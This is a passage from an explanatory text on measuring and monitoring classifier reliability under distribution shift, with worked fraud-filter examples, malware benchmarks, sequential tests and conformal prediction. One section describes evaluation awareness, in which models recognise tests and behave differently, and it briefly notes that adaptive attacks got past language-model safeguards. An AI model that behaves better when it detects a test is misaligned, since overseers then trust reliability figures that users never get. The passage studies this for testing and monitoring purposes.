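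Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed that much of this success came from the way researchers had split their data. They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When they divided the apps at random into training and test sets, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. In real use, a detector has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained.

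The share of malware in the test also affects the score. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even in the correct time order, but a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the time-ordered test to over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, held out the last month of both years as a baseline, and tested the detectors on later years without retraining. The table shows the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method, which missed the least malware in each period. We calculated the last column for a phone on which 10% of new apps are malware.

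| Apps from | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 6.7% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The overall error rate roughly tripled, but the share of malware missed rose 37-fold, a drop from 1.8 nines to 0.2. These are averages, and results varied greatly between years. The labels may also make the detector look better than it is. Haque and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest. Malware that no antivirus program recognised was therefore counted as harmless, just as fraud that customers never notice is counted as legitimate.

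*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that shares three authors with this one, shows how much retraining can help. LightGBM trained on 2013 apps alone had an F1 score of 0.92 on 2014 apps, 0.40 on those from 2016–17 and 0.36 on those from 2018–25. A method that picks 400 apps a month, obtains their correct labels and retrains scored 0.96, 0.87 and 0.71 in the same periods, but a competing method with the same number of labels a month finished at 0.21. An extended version of the earlier work, *TESSERACT* (2024), also warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

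It is hard to tell how much of this decline the opponents caused. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had changed more than those of malware. Android also changes, and a detector may miss new malware simply because it uses newer components. But there is direct evidence that opponents adapt. According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public detection services and revise them until no detector raises an alarm, so the detectors help select the malware they later miss.

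For this reason, an error rate measured against past attackers can't be used as the frequency of errors against future ones. Suppose the fraud filter missed 1% of last year's frauds. That figure depends on the mix of frauds thieves tried last year, and a thief who can generate variations automatically doesn't draw from that mix. Even if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts would give him a 99% chance of getting at least one through. He would then repeat the one that worked, and the filter would miss close to 100% of the repeats. The earlier limit on the error rate holds only if there is a maximum for how much more frequent any input can become, but here the thief controls that frequency. The bank can restore some limit by restricting the number of attempts per card or per merchant, which protects it without making the filter more accurate.

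The bank could instead train on one past year, test on the next, and repeat this for every pair of consecutive years on record. This estimates how often bad years occur, provided future thieves adapt about as fast as past ones did. But there are few years to test on, and even ten good ones in a row would leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next is bad. A guarantee that covers every input within stated limits doesn't depend on how thieves behave, but it isn't a probability.

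Safeguards on language models have the same weakness. Testers who adapted their attacks to a particular safeguard have gotten past it far more often than originally reported.

### Systems that recognise tests

Borrowers and thieves change their behavior in response to a system, but a test can also go wrong because the system responds to the test. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. If the model also behaves differently in the two cases, its test results come from a different distribution than its results in real use.

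Suppose a model never fails when it takes a demand for a test and fails 1% of the time when it takes a demand for real use. It recognises 90% of tests and wrongly takes 10% of real demands for tests. Its error rate is then

in the test: 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%,
in use: 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 1% = 0.9%.

The test gives a reliability of three nines (99.9%), but users get about two (99%). If the next version recognises 99.9% of tests as tests and nothing else changes, the test will give five nines and users will still get about two. Adding more test demands doesn't help, because the confidence bound only moves closer to the system's reliability under test, which is higher than the reliability users get.

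Testers have to guess which tests the model failed to recognise. If they knew, they could calculate its error rate on those tests alone. This would give the correct figure of 1% for the first version. For the second version, only about 300 of the 300,000 tests would be unrecognised, enough to support a claim of two nines at most.

Measurements of how often models recognise tests vary, partly because the methods differ. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a newer benchmark from LASR Labs, reports that leading models can often recognise tests, and finds two sources of error in earlier measurements. One is the choice of model that wrote the replies in the transcripts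 of real use, which accounts for 11% of the variation in the results, enough to change the ranking of models. The other is the wording of the question, because a wording that works well for one model can leave another close to guessing. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't recognise tests.

A model's written remarks about being tested are also unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with openly available parameters and found that all of them distinguish tests from real use internally. *Xeno-Interpretability* notes that researchers can detect such a distinction even when it has little connection with what the model writes. Still, some evaluators already treat written remarks as a reason to stop. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model because it so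 often remarked that it was being tested.

Recognising a test makes the figure inaccurate only if the model then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and changed behaviour as separate questions, and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. In the example above, a model that recognised every test but failed 1% of the time whether or not it was being tested would get an accurate figure. Testers can check whether a model acts differently by running the same demands with and without the signs of a test, such as an implausibly tidy scenario, and comparing the failure rates. This works only for signs that the testers have noticed.

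### Failures too rare to find

Some failures would be so harmful that even one is too many, and a system that behaves well in tests might still produce them very rarely. A system that fails this way once in a billion demands has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests, but would fail about ten times in ten billion demands in use. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes to estimate such probabilities without finding any input that causes a failure. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest something like a doomsday device.

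A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. The Center would describe a range of inputs by a probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, instead of running the network on individual inputs. It would then calculate approximately how each layer changes that distribution. A second program, the *catastrophe detector*, evaluates the assistant's suggestions, and the Center treats it as the last part of the same network. The final distribution therefore gives the probability of a catastrophe. For example, suppose a suggestion counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

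The weak point is the assumption of independence, as it was for voting. If the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1/100. The Center's own example is a network that calculates a complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. The layer-by-layer method doesn't keep a record of how the first result was calculated, so it treats the two as separate coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. The Center calls this version of the method fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly to illustrate the idea.

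The Center also admits that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, an older approach, in experiments. Kim and colleagues used a form of it to steer their mathematics questions towards likely failures. The proposal also relies on a catastrophe detector, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably. The Center proposes giving a weaker but trusted AI system more time to check each suggestion, but concedes that a much more capable system might get a harmful suggestion past it.

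Even a perfect method would give the probability of failure only for the distribution that the testers chose. In an appendix on distributional shift, the Center accepts that this estimate might be of little use for judging the risk in practice, and offers two partial remedies. Testers can add noise to the training inputs, which widens the distribution to include some inputs that cause catastrophic failures, though many of these will be unrealistic. They can also calculate how likely a team that invents difficult inputs is to find one that causes a failure, instead of waiting for the team to find it.

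Neither remedy covers a system that is waiting for one particular input. The Center's example is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system predicts somebody will solve one day. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't produce the input, so their distribution gives it a probability of almost zero, although it may be almost certain to turn up in use. The Center hopes to deal with this by including in the estimate all the information the system has about its future inputs, but it doesn't yet have a method.

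## Detecting that a figure no longer holds

The bank can calculate how a change affects its filter only if it knows about the change, and often nobody tells it. Customers' habits drift or thieves try something new, and the filter goes on passing and blocking payments as before. If the bank eventually learns which payments were fraudulent, it can detect a higher error rate by counting errors, though this may take a long time. If it never learns, it has to rely on assumptions that it can't check.

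### Counting errors without crying wolf

Suppose the bank's staff check a random sample of payments every week and run a standard significance test with a 1% chance of a false alarm. After 52 weekly tests on separate samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%. Pooling the samples reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates a standard confidence bound that is wrong 10% of the time if calculated once. When the bound was recalculated as data came in, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose well above 10%.

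A *sequential test* lets the bank look after every payment. One way to understand it is as a series of bets that the error rate has doubled from p to 2p. The bank starts with an imaginary £1 and updates it after each checked payment:

1. If the filter was wrong, multiply the money by 2.
2. If the filter was right, multiply it by (1 − 2p)/(1 − p), which at three nines is about 0.999.
3. If the money reaches £100, raise an alarm.

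Each factor is how many times more likely the result is at an error rate of 2p than at p. If the error rate is still p, the expected factor is

p × 2 + (1 − p) × (1 − 2p)/(1 − p) = 1,

so the bets are fair. A gambler who makes fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning £1 into £100, however long he plays. Mathematicians call the running total a *martingale* and this limit *Ville's inequality*. The bank can therefore watch forever with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

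If the error rate really has doubled, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

2p · ln 2 + (1 − 2p) · ln((1 − 2p)/(1 − p)) ≈ 0.386p

per payment. It has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6, which takes about 4.6/0.386p ≈ 12/p payments. At three nines that is 12,000 payments, with about 24 errors where the bank expected 12. At five nines it is 1.2 million. If staff check 1,000 payments a day, the bank will notice the doubling after 12 days in the first case and more than three years in the second.

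The table gives the approximate number of checked payments for other increases, if the bank bets on an increase of the right size.

| Increase in the error rate | Starting from three nines | Starting from five nines |
|---|---|---|
| By 10% | 950,000 | 95 million |
| By 50% | 43,000 | 4.3 million |
| To twice the old rate | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| To ten times the old rate | 330 | 33,000 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds a similar pattern for a more general test, where the expected delay is shorter when the error rate has risen more. The bank won't know the size of the increase in advance, but it can split its £1 between bets on several sizes. With three equal bets, the bet on the right size has to grow 300-fold instead of 100-fold, which takes about 24% longer.

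A collapse in reliability is easy to detect, even in a very good system. If a new rule on gambling payments takes a filter from five nines to two, a bet on a large increase in the error rate will usually raise the alarm within a couple of hundred checked payments. Moderate declines are harder to detect, and they stay hidden longer the better the system was.

The simple bet also takes longer to detect a change that comes late, because the bank keeps losing money while the filter is working well. After 12,000 payments at the old rate of three nines, the bank typically has less than 3 pence left, and once the error rate doubles it needs about 9,500 extra payments just to get back to £1. To avoid this, the bank can start a new bet at every payment and raise an alarm when any of them succeeds. With so many bets, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the guarantee is now about how often false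 alarms occur. If each bet has a false-alarm limit of 1%, a classic result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite guarantees an average of only 100 payments before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of a million payments, the bank must wait for a bet to reach £1 million before raising an alarm, and noticing a doubling can take about 36/p payments instead of 12/p.

### Ignoring harmless changes

The bets above assume that the bank knows the old error rate exactly and cares about any increase. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas drops both assumptions. The user chooses a tolerance, the largest increase that doesn't matter. From the old test, the method calculates an upper confidence bound U on the old error rate. After each new demand with a known answer, it calculates a lower bound L on the average error rate since deployment, using a formula that is valid at every moment, not just at one chosen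 in advance. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance.

If U has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong and L has at most a 0.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds even if the new demands don't come from one fixed distribution, so it covers gradual drift and any mixture of covariate, label and concept shift.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, set the tolerance at ten percentage points, and fed the network distorted digits. Digits moved within the frame consistently caused alarms, but blurred digits and digits with a zigzag drawn across them didn't, even though moving a digit is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, they monitored prediction sets that were meant to miss the correct answer at most 10% of the time. Only the thickest of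 three levels of fog consistently raised the miss rate by more than the tolerance of five points. A test for any change would have treated all of these distortions as reasons for alarm.

Tolerances of five or ten points are far too wide for a filter with three nines, which has an error rate of only 0.1%. The bank could use the method's relative version, which raises an alarm when L exceeds a multiple of U, but U may be much higher than the true error rate. Suppose the bank established three nines with 3,000 clean payments, so that U is 0.1%, while the true rate was 0.01%. The error rate can then rise tenfold without an alarm. This is acceptable if the bank only wants to know whether the contract's claim still holds, but not if it wants early warning.

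An average that goes back to launch can also hide a recent problem. If a filter works well for a year and its error rate then doubles, the average a month later is only about 8% above the old rate. Restarting the test at intervals fixes this but weakens the limit on false alarms.

### Betting on ranks

Counting errors wastes information when errors are rare, because almost every payment gives the same result. *Conformal test martingales* instead score how badly each prediction fits the correct answer, for example by the gap between a predicted and an actual amount, and rank each new score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so nobody can make money by betting on its position.

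*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets that multiply the money by 1 + ε(r − 0.5), where r is the share of scores at least as bad as the new one and ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet that predictions will be unusually bad uses ε = −1. A prediction with r = 0.02 then multiplies the money by 1.48, and one with r = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As before, if the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100 times the initial stake, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

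The standard version reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. In an experiment on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of patients so that the model's prediction intervals contained the correct answer more often than before, and the standard version still raised an alarm. Their weighted version did not. It weights each earlier score by the density ratio of its input, so it compares the new score with what the old results would look like under the new mix. It raises an alarm when the answers to given inputs have changed (concept shift) or when the mix of inputs has moved too far for the weights to correct (extreme covariate shift). A second martingale tracks only the inputs to help distinguish the two. If both martingales raise an alarm, the likely cause is extreme covariate shift, and if only the main one does, it is probably concept shift.

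On three datasets with concept shift, the new tests raised an alarm after 116 to 190 demands on average, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas after 537 to 803, both with a false-alarm limit of 1%. When the team allowed occasional false alarms and used restarting versions of both, the advantage was small on one dataset and disappeared on another. The models had a target error rate of 10%, so these delays can't be applied to a system with five nines. The main theorem was false as first published, and Prinster and colleagues added a missing condition, which they say their test for covariate shift always meets.

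### A few answers and many guesses

Checking every payment is expensive, so the bank might have a second model guess the correct answers to most of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many such guesses with a small number of correct answers. Suppose the second model judges 100,000 payments and concludes that the filter got 0.30% of them wrong. On another 5,000 payments, which staff also check, the second model finds 20 errors (0.40%) and the staff find ten (0.20%). The second model therefore overstates the error rate by 0.20 points, and the corrected estimate is

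0.30% + 0.20% − 0.40% = 0.10%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the second model is, and the false-alarm limit holds without any assumption about that model. The model's quality affects only how much checking the bank avoids, and the reduction is large only if the model misjudges payments much less often than the filter does. For a filter with three nines, the second model would need well over three nines, and the bank may not have such a model.

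### Comparing inputs

If no correct answers arrive, the bank can still test whether the payments have changed. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) does this for robots. Its method pairs each new observation with a random old one, and a small neural network guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network will be right half the time, however well it was trained. Each right guess multiplies a running score by 1.46, each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54, and an alarm is raised if the score reaches 100. After each guess, the network trains on the new observation, so it can learn to recognise changes that nobody foresaw.

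At these stakes, an alarm requires at least 13 right guesses in a row. Hindy and colleagues came close to that minimum with their simulated aircraft, where the alarm came after an average of 15 taxi runs when the camera was failing and 22 at the new airport. An older martingale test took 38 and 63 runs. They ran one detector on the camera images and another on the system's outputs, which are estimates of the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line. A failing camera changes the images but not the pattern of the estimates, while a new airport changes both, so which detectors raise an alarm points to the cause.

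Such a detector can respond long before anyone could count enough errors. Luo and colleagues give the example of a machine that keeps working while a bolt slowly loosens, until the bolt falls out. A monitor that tracked only the machine's performance would detect nothing until then.

The speed of detection depends on how different the new inputs look, not on how much harm they do. Luo and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee a detection time, because a change may be too small to distinguish from chance. Such a small change can still matter for a filter with five nines. If one payment in 100,000 is of a new kind and the filter gets them all wrong, its error rate doubles. But only about one in 100,000 pairs of old and new payments would contain a payment of the new kind, so the network would have almost nothing to detect.

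### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer, and confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use this to estimate the error rate on new cases. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. If a filter got 2% of old payments wrong, and 2% had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 5% of new payments fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 5%.

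The method's accuracy estimates were typically two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. For newly collected ImageNet photographs, the version that usually did best was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But when the pictures in a class showed subtypes that were missing from training (as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others), it was off by 7 to 18 points. Even 0.8 points is eight times the error rate of a system with three nines. If such a system made ten errors in a test of 10,000 demands, its ten least confident answers would determine the threshold.

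Detecting a change in confidence is easier than estimating accuracy, but small samples limit both. Jafarzadeh and colleagues print the confidence scores for six batches of 100 images and ask readers to guess which three contain extra unfamiliar images. Those three were drawn with 3%, 5% and 20% unfamiliar images, compared with 1% for a normal batch, and the smaller shares are hard to spot. About a fifth of all batches drawn at 3% contain at most one unfamiliar image, so even a perfect detector would find no more in them than in a typical normal batch.

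*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting performance without correct answers, including the one by Garg and colleagues, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. It tested whether a method's higher scores went with higher true accuracy, which is easier than predicting the accuracy itself. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, such as added blur or noise, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, image backgrounds or groups of people. Earlier papers had relied most on artificial corruptions, which make up only four of the 29 datasets, so their results made the methods look more dependable than they are. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.8 points, since a method can estimate every model's accuracy closely and still rank similarly accurate models in the wrong order.

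One suspected cause is that all the evidence comes from the model's own outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that this evidence becomes unreliable under shift because the predictions are biased, and adds signals from a second, more broadly trained model. That can help when the second model makes different mistakes, but it doesn't remove the basic obstacle.

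### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and assumptions about how the data changed together determine the probability of every answer for every new input. The old data and new inputs never determine these probabilities without such assumptions.

To see why, suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, half of all frauds look suspicious, and so does one honest payment in 10,000. The filter blocks whatever looks suspicious, about 0.06% of payments, and its error rate is also about 0.06%. One day the share of suspicious-looking payments rises to 0.51%. There are at least two explanations:

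- Fraud has become ten times as common (label shift). The filter now misses frauds amounting to 0.5% of payments, and its error rate is 0.51%.
- Suspicious-looking payments have become more common, but each is as likely to be fraudulent as before (covariate shift). The error rate is about 0.13%.

The payments look the same in both cases, and so do the filter's decisions and confidence scores. Any method that gives the right answer in one case must be wrong by a factor of nearly four in the other. Collecting more payments doesn't help, because those would also look the same in both cases.

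Concept shift can be invisible. The bank's new rule on gambling sites, for example, does not change the payments, the filter's decisions or its confidence. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance without correct answers commonly assume that P(y | x) stays the same, and most research has also assumed that the change has a single known source. In practice, the population can change at the same time as a data fault occurs, such as a field arriving empty. The bank therefore needs at least a small, continuing supply of checked payments, however good its other monitors are.

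### How monitoring misleads

Even with checked payments, monitors can give a false picture in several ways, most of which leave recognisable traces.

The most common nuisance is an alarm about harmless drift, where an input monitor keeps raising alarms while the error rate on checked payments stays level. Many monitors make it worse. If the bank watches 50 details of each payment separately, each with a 1% limit on false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm can be about 40% even if no detail has changed. Staff who have investigated a dozen such alarms may ignore the next one. The bank can sensibly respond to an input alarm with extra checking, and wait until it has counted the errors before deciding whether to retrain or adjust the filter.

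When correct answers arrive late, recent performance looks better than it was. Suppose customers report half of the missed frauds within a month and the rest later. If the bank treats every unreported payment as honest, last month's count of missed frauds will be half its true value, so a real doubling will look like no change. A graph of the monthly counts always dips at its right-hand end, and each month's count keeps rising for months afterwards. The bank should compare months at the same age, for instance by counting only frauds reported within 30 days of the payment. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can also use batches of late answers, but its alarm will be delayed by at least as long as the answers are.

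Sometimes a system's output affects which of its errors become known. If a bank's fraud filter passes a fraudulent payment, the customer will probably complain. If it blocks an honest one, the payment never happens, and the bank may never find out that it was honest. Suppose the filter starts to block every purchase at a new chain of shops. Frauds at those shops no longer lead to complaints, so the measured error rate falls while the true one rises. The bank can look for this pattern by checking whether the filter is blocking a growing share of payments while its measured error rate falls. To estimate the missing errors, the bank can pick 1% of blocked payments at random, phone the customers, and count each wrongly blocked payment as 100.

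An average can also stay flat while performance on one group of demands gets much worse, and only separate figures for each group will show the change. In the same way, the overall error rate of the veterans' risk formula did not show that false alarms were a growing share of the people it flagged. Luo and colleagues warn that martingale tests based on a predictor's scores can miss a shift if overall performance stays the same but the failures move to more critical situations.

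Testing groups separately can also reveal a change much sooner. Suppose the filter's error rate rises from 0.1% to 5% on 1% of payments, such as those made by customers abroad. The overall rate rises only to about 0.15%, and by the earlier table the bank needs about 43,000 checked payments to detect the change. A separate test for customers abroad would usually raise an alarm after about 40 of their payments. If the bank runs 20 such tests, each bet has to turn £1 into £2,000 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 1%, which raises the number of payments needed to about 60.

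## Guarantees that adjust as errors come in

When an alarm sounds, the bank's staff still have to decide what to do about the filter. Another approach lets the filter return more than one answer for a doubtful payment, and makes it do so more often after each mistake. One such method keeps the long-run rate of mistakes close to a target however the payments change, but this guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

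### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns the output of any model into prediction sets that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the bank wants sets that miss the correct answer for at most 0.1% of payments. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It takes 9,999 past payments that played no part in training the filter, and scores how badly the correct answer to each one fits the filter's output. A simple score is one minus the probability that the filter gave to the correct answer. If the filter gave a fraudulent payment a 30% chance of being fraud, the score is 0.7.
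2. It sorts the scores and takes the 9,990th smallest as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.98.
3. For a new payment, it scores both possible answers and puts every answer with a score of 0.98 or less in the set.

An answer therefore enters the set if the filter gives it a probability of at least 2%. A payment with a 0.5% chance of fraud gets only the answer "honest" and goes through. A payment with a 30% chance gets both answers, and the bank sends it to a clerk.

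The set misses only if the score of the new payment's correct answer is among the ten highest of all 10,000 scores, old and new. If the new payment is no different from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 10,000 ranks, so the chance of a miss is ten in 10,000, or 0.1%. The proof holds even for a bad model, but a bad model leads to a higher threshold, so more payments get both answers.

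The step about ranks assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Drift breaks the assumption. If scores tend to rise over time, for example, the newest payment is more likely than the others to be in the top ten. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of election night in 2020, when The Washington Post used a conformal method to predict vote totals by county. Counties don't finish counting in random order, since large urban ones tend to report later than small rural ones and the east coast reports before the west.

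Even without drift, the 0.1% is an average over all the samples of past payments that the bank might have drawn. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that any single sample may give a threshold with a higher miss rate. At a 0.1% target, the bank needs at least 999 past payments, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. The true miss rate then has about a 37% chance of being above 0.1%. The bank could claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 0.3%, as under the rule of three. A target of 0.001%, or five nines, needs at least 99,999 past payments.

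### Weighting past cases for a known shift

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restored the guarantee for cases where the mix of inputs has changed by a known density ratio w(x). Their method, *weighted conformal prediction*, gives the score of each past payment xᵢ a share of

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new payment. The new payment's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an infinitely high score, because nobody knows its real score yet. The threshold is the score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 99.9%.

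This works because each payment's share is the probability that it is the new one when all n + 1 payments are shuffled together. Without a shift, these probabilities are equal. With a shift, a gift-card purchase of a kind that has become ten times as frequent is ten times as likely to be the new one as a payment of a kind that is as frequent as before. The rest of the proof is the same as without a shift.

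If the new payment's own share is above 0.1%, the past scores' shares add up to less than 99.9%, and the set has to contain every answer. With 9,999 past payments, this happens to any kind of payment that has become more than about ten times as frequent. The bank would have to send all such payments to a clerk, which is safe but expensive.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA aerofoils. They created the shift themselves, by sampling some measurements more often than others, so they knew the true ratio. The target was 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the values without a shift and 82.2% with it, and weighting by the true ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between the 5,000 random splits of the data than it had without a shift, because a few heavily weighted measurements counted for a lot.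 A popular rule of thumb puts the effective size of a weighted sample at

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The rule of thumb gives about 5,500 for the 10,000 old payments reweighted to match December's gift cards, but they were only as useful as about 1,000 fresh payments for estimating the error rate, because the rule ignores where the errors fall.

In practice the bank has to estimate the weights. When Tibshirani and colleagues did this with two kinds of classifier, average coverage was 91.0% for both. In about 2% of cases, one of them, a random forest, gave a probability of 100% that a measurement came from the shifted data. This made the measurement's weight infinite, so the team had to cap the classifier's probabilities at 99%. Even then, some of its intervals were much longer than those from the other classifier.

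The bank's weights would probably be worse than the aerofoil ones, because payments have dozens of inputs and aerofoils have five. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025), which deals with missing data, proves that the miss rate can exceed the target by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one implied by the estimated weights. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) uses a similar bound. If the distance is one percentage point, the miss rate could reach 11% for a 10% target, which hardly matters, but it could reach 1.1% for a 0.1% target.

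The distance can exaggerate the harm. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes an estimate with a distance of 19 points that distorted the distribution of scores by only 0.3 points, because most of its errors were in details that didn't affect the scores. The estimate still couldn't support a guarantee with a stated confidence, because its largest weight was 36, when the true maximum was about four, and weights that large required a safety margin of 20 points at a target of 10%. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) works out how coverage varies when the weights are estimates, but only if the ratio follows a formula with a fixed set of parameters.

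All of this assumes that the correct answers to given inputs have not changed. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), the standard method also requires that the new distribution not depend on the particular data the bank has collected. A thief who adapts to the filter's threshold violates that condition, because the threshold comes from those data.

### Adaptive conformal inference

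Gibbs and Candès gave up on estimating the shift. Their method, *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), uses a working error level aₜ in place of the target, and changes it after each case:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g · (a − errₜ).

Here a is the target miss rate, g is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it didn't. The threshold for case t is set so that a share 1 − aₜ of past scores are at or below it, so lowering the level aₜ makes the sets larger. With a target of 10% and g = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05, so nine hits cancel one miss.

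The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, because the level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the level is below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next case is a hit and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and the level falls. Since each step is smaller than g, the level always stays between −g and 1 + g.

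Now add up the steps. After T cases with M misses,

final level = a₁ + g · (aT − M),

and rearranging gives

M/T − a = (a₁ − final level) / (gT).

The final level is between −g and 1 + g, so the gap between the miss rate M/T and the target satisfies

|M/T − a| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (gT).

If the level starts at the target and g is 0.005, the method comes within 1.8 percentage points of a 10% target after 10,000 cases. With a 0.1% target, the bound takes about 200,000 cases to narrow to 0.1 percentage points.

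The bound limits how far the miss rate can go above or below the target, but the two limits are very unequal. When the target is low, the limit is much looser below the target, where the method is too cautious. The number of misses can exceed aT by at most (a₁ + g)/g, however long the method runs, because the final level is at least −g. The table shows what this means for three settings.

| Target | Step size | Most misses above target, ever | Two-sided bound after 10,000 cases | Level after one miss at the start |
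|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 21 | 1.8 points | 9.55% |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1.2 | 2.0 points | Below zero for about 800 cases |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | 21 | 200 points (no information) | 0.095% |

In the second row, the bank almost never exceeds its target, but a single miss takes the level from 0.1% to about −0.4%, and each hit restores only 0.0005 percentage points. For the next 800 or so payments, every set contains both answers, so clerks have to look at every payment. The smaller step in the third row avoids this, but the bank may have about 21 more misses than planned before the sets widen fully. Gibbs and Candès's theory suggests a step proportional to the square root of the typical change in the ideal level from one case to the next, but the bank doesn't know that change in advance.

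The bound needs no assumption about how the data are generated, but it does need a prediction set that is certain to contain the correct answer. For a fraud filter, this is the set containing both "fraudulent" and "honest", since every payment is one or the other. An image classifier has no such set if it can be shown a picture from an unfamiliar class, because the correct answer isn't on its list of labels. If such pictures keep coming, the level falls without limit and the prediction sets continue to miss the correct answer.

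Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on daily stock prices, predicting how much each stock would move, with a 90% coverage target. They examined twelve stocks and report that ACI did well on all of them, but they show results for only four, chosen because a fixed level had clearly failed on them. Over rolling periods of 500 trading days, ACI's coverage differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. The fixed level failed for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. However, a 500-day average can hide a bad week, because five misses in five days lower it by only one percentage point.

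The good results also depended on the score, which divided each prediction error by the predicted volatility. Without this division, coverage varied much more, because errors grow in turbulent markets and the level then has to adjust further.

They also replayed the 2020 election with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%.

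### What an average over time leaves out

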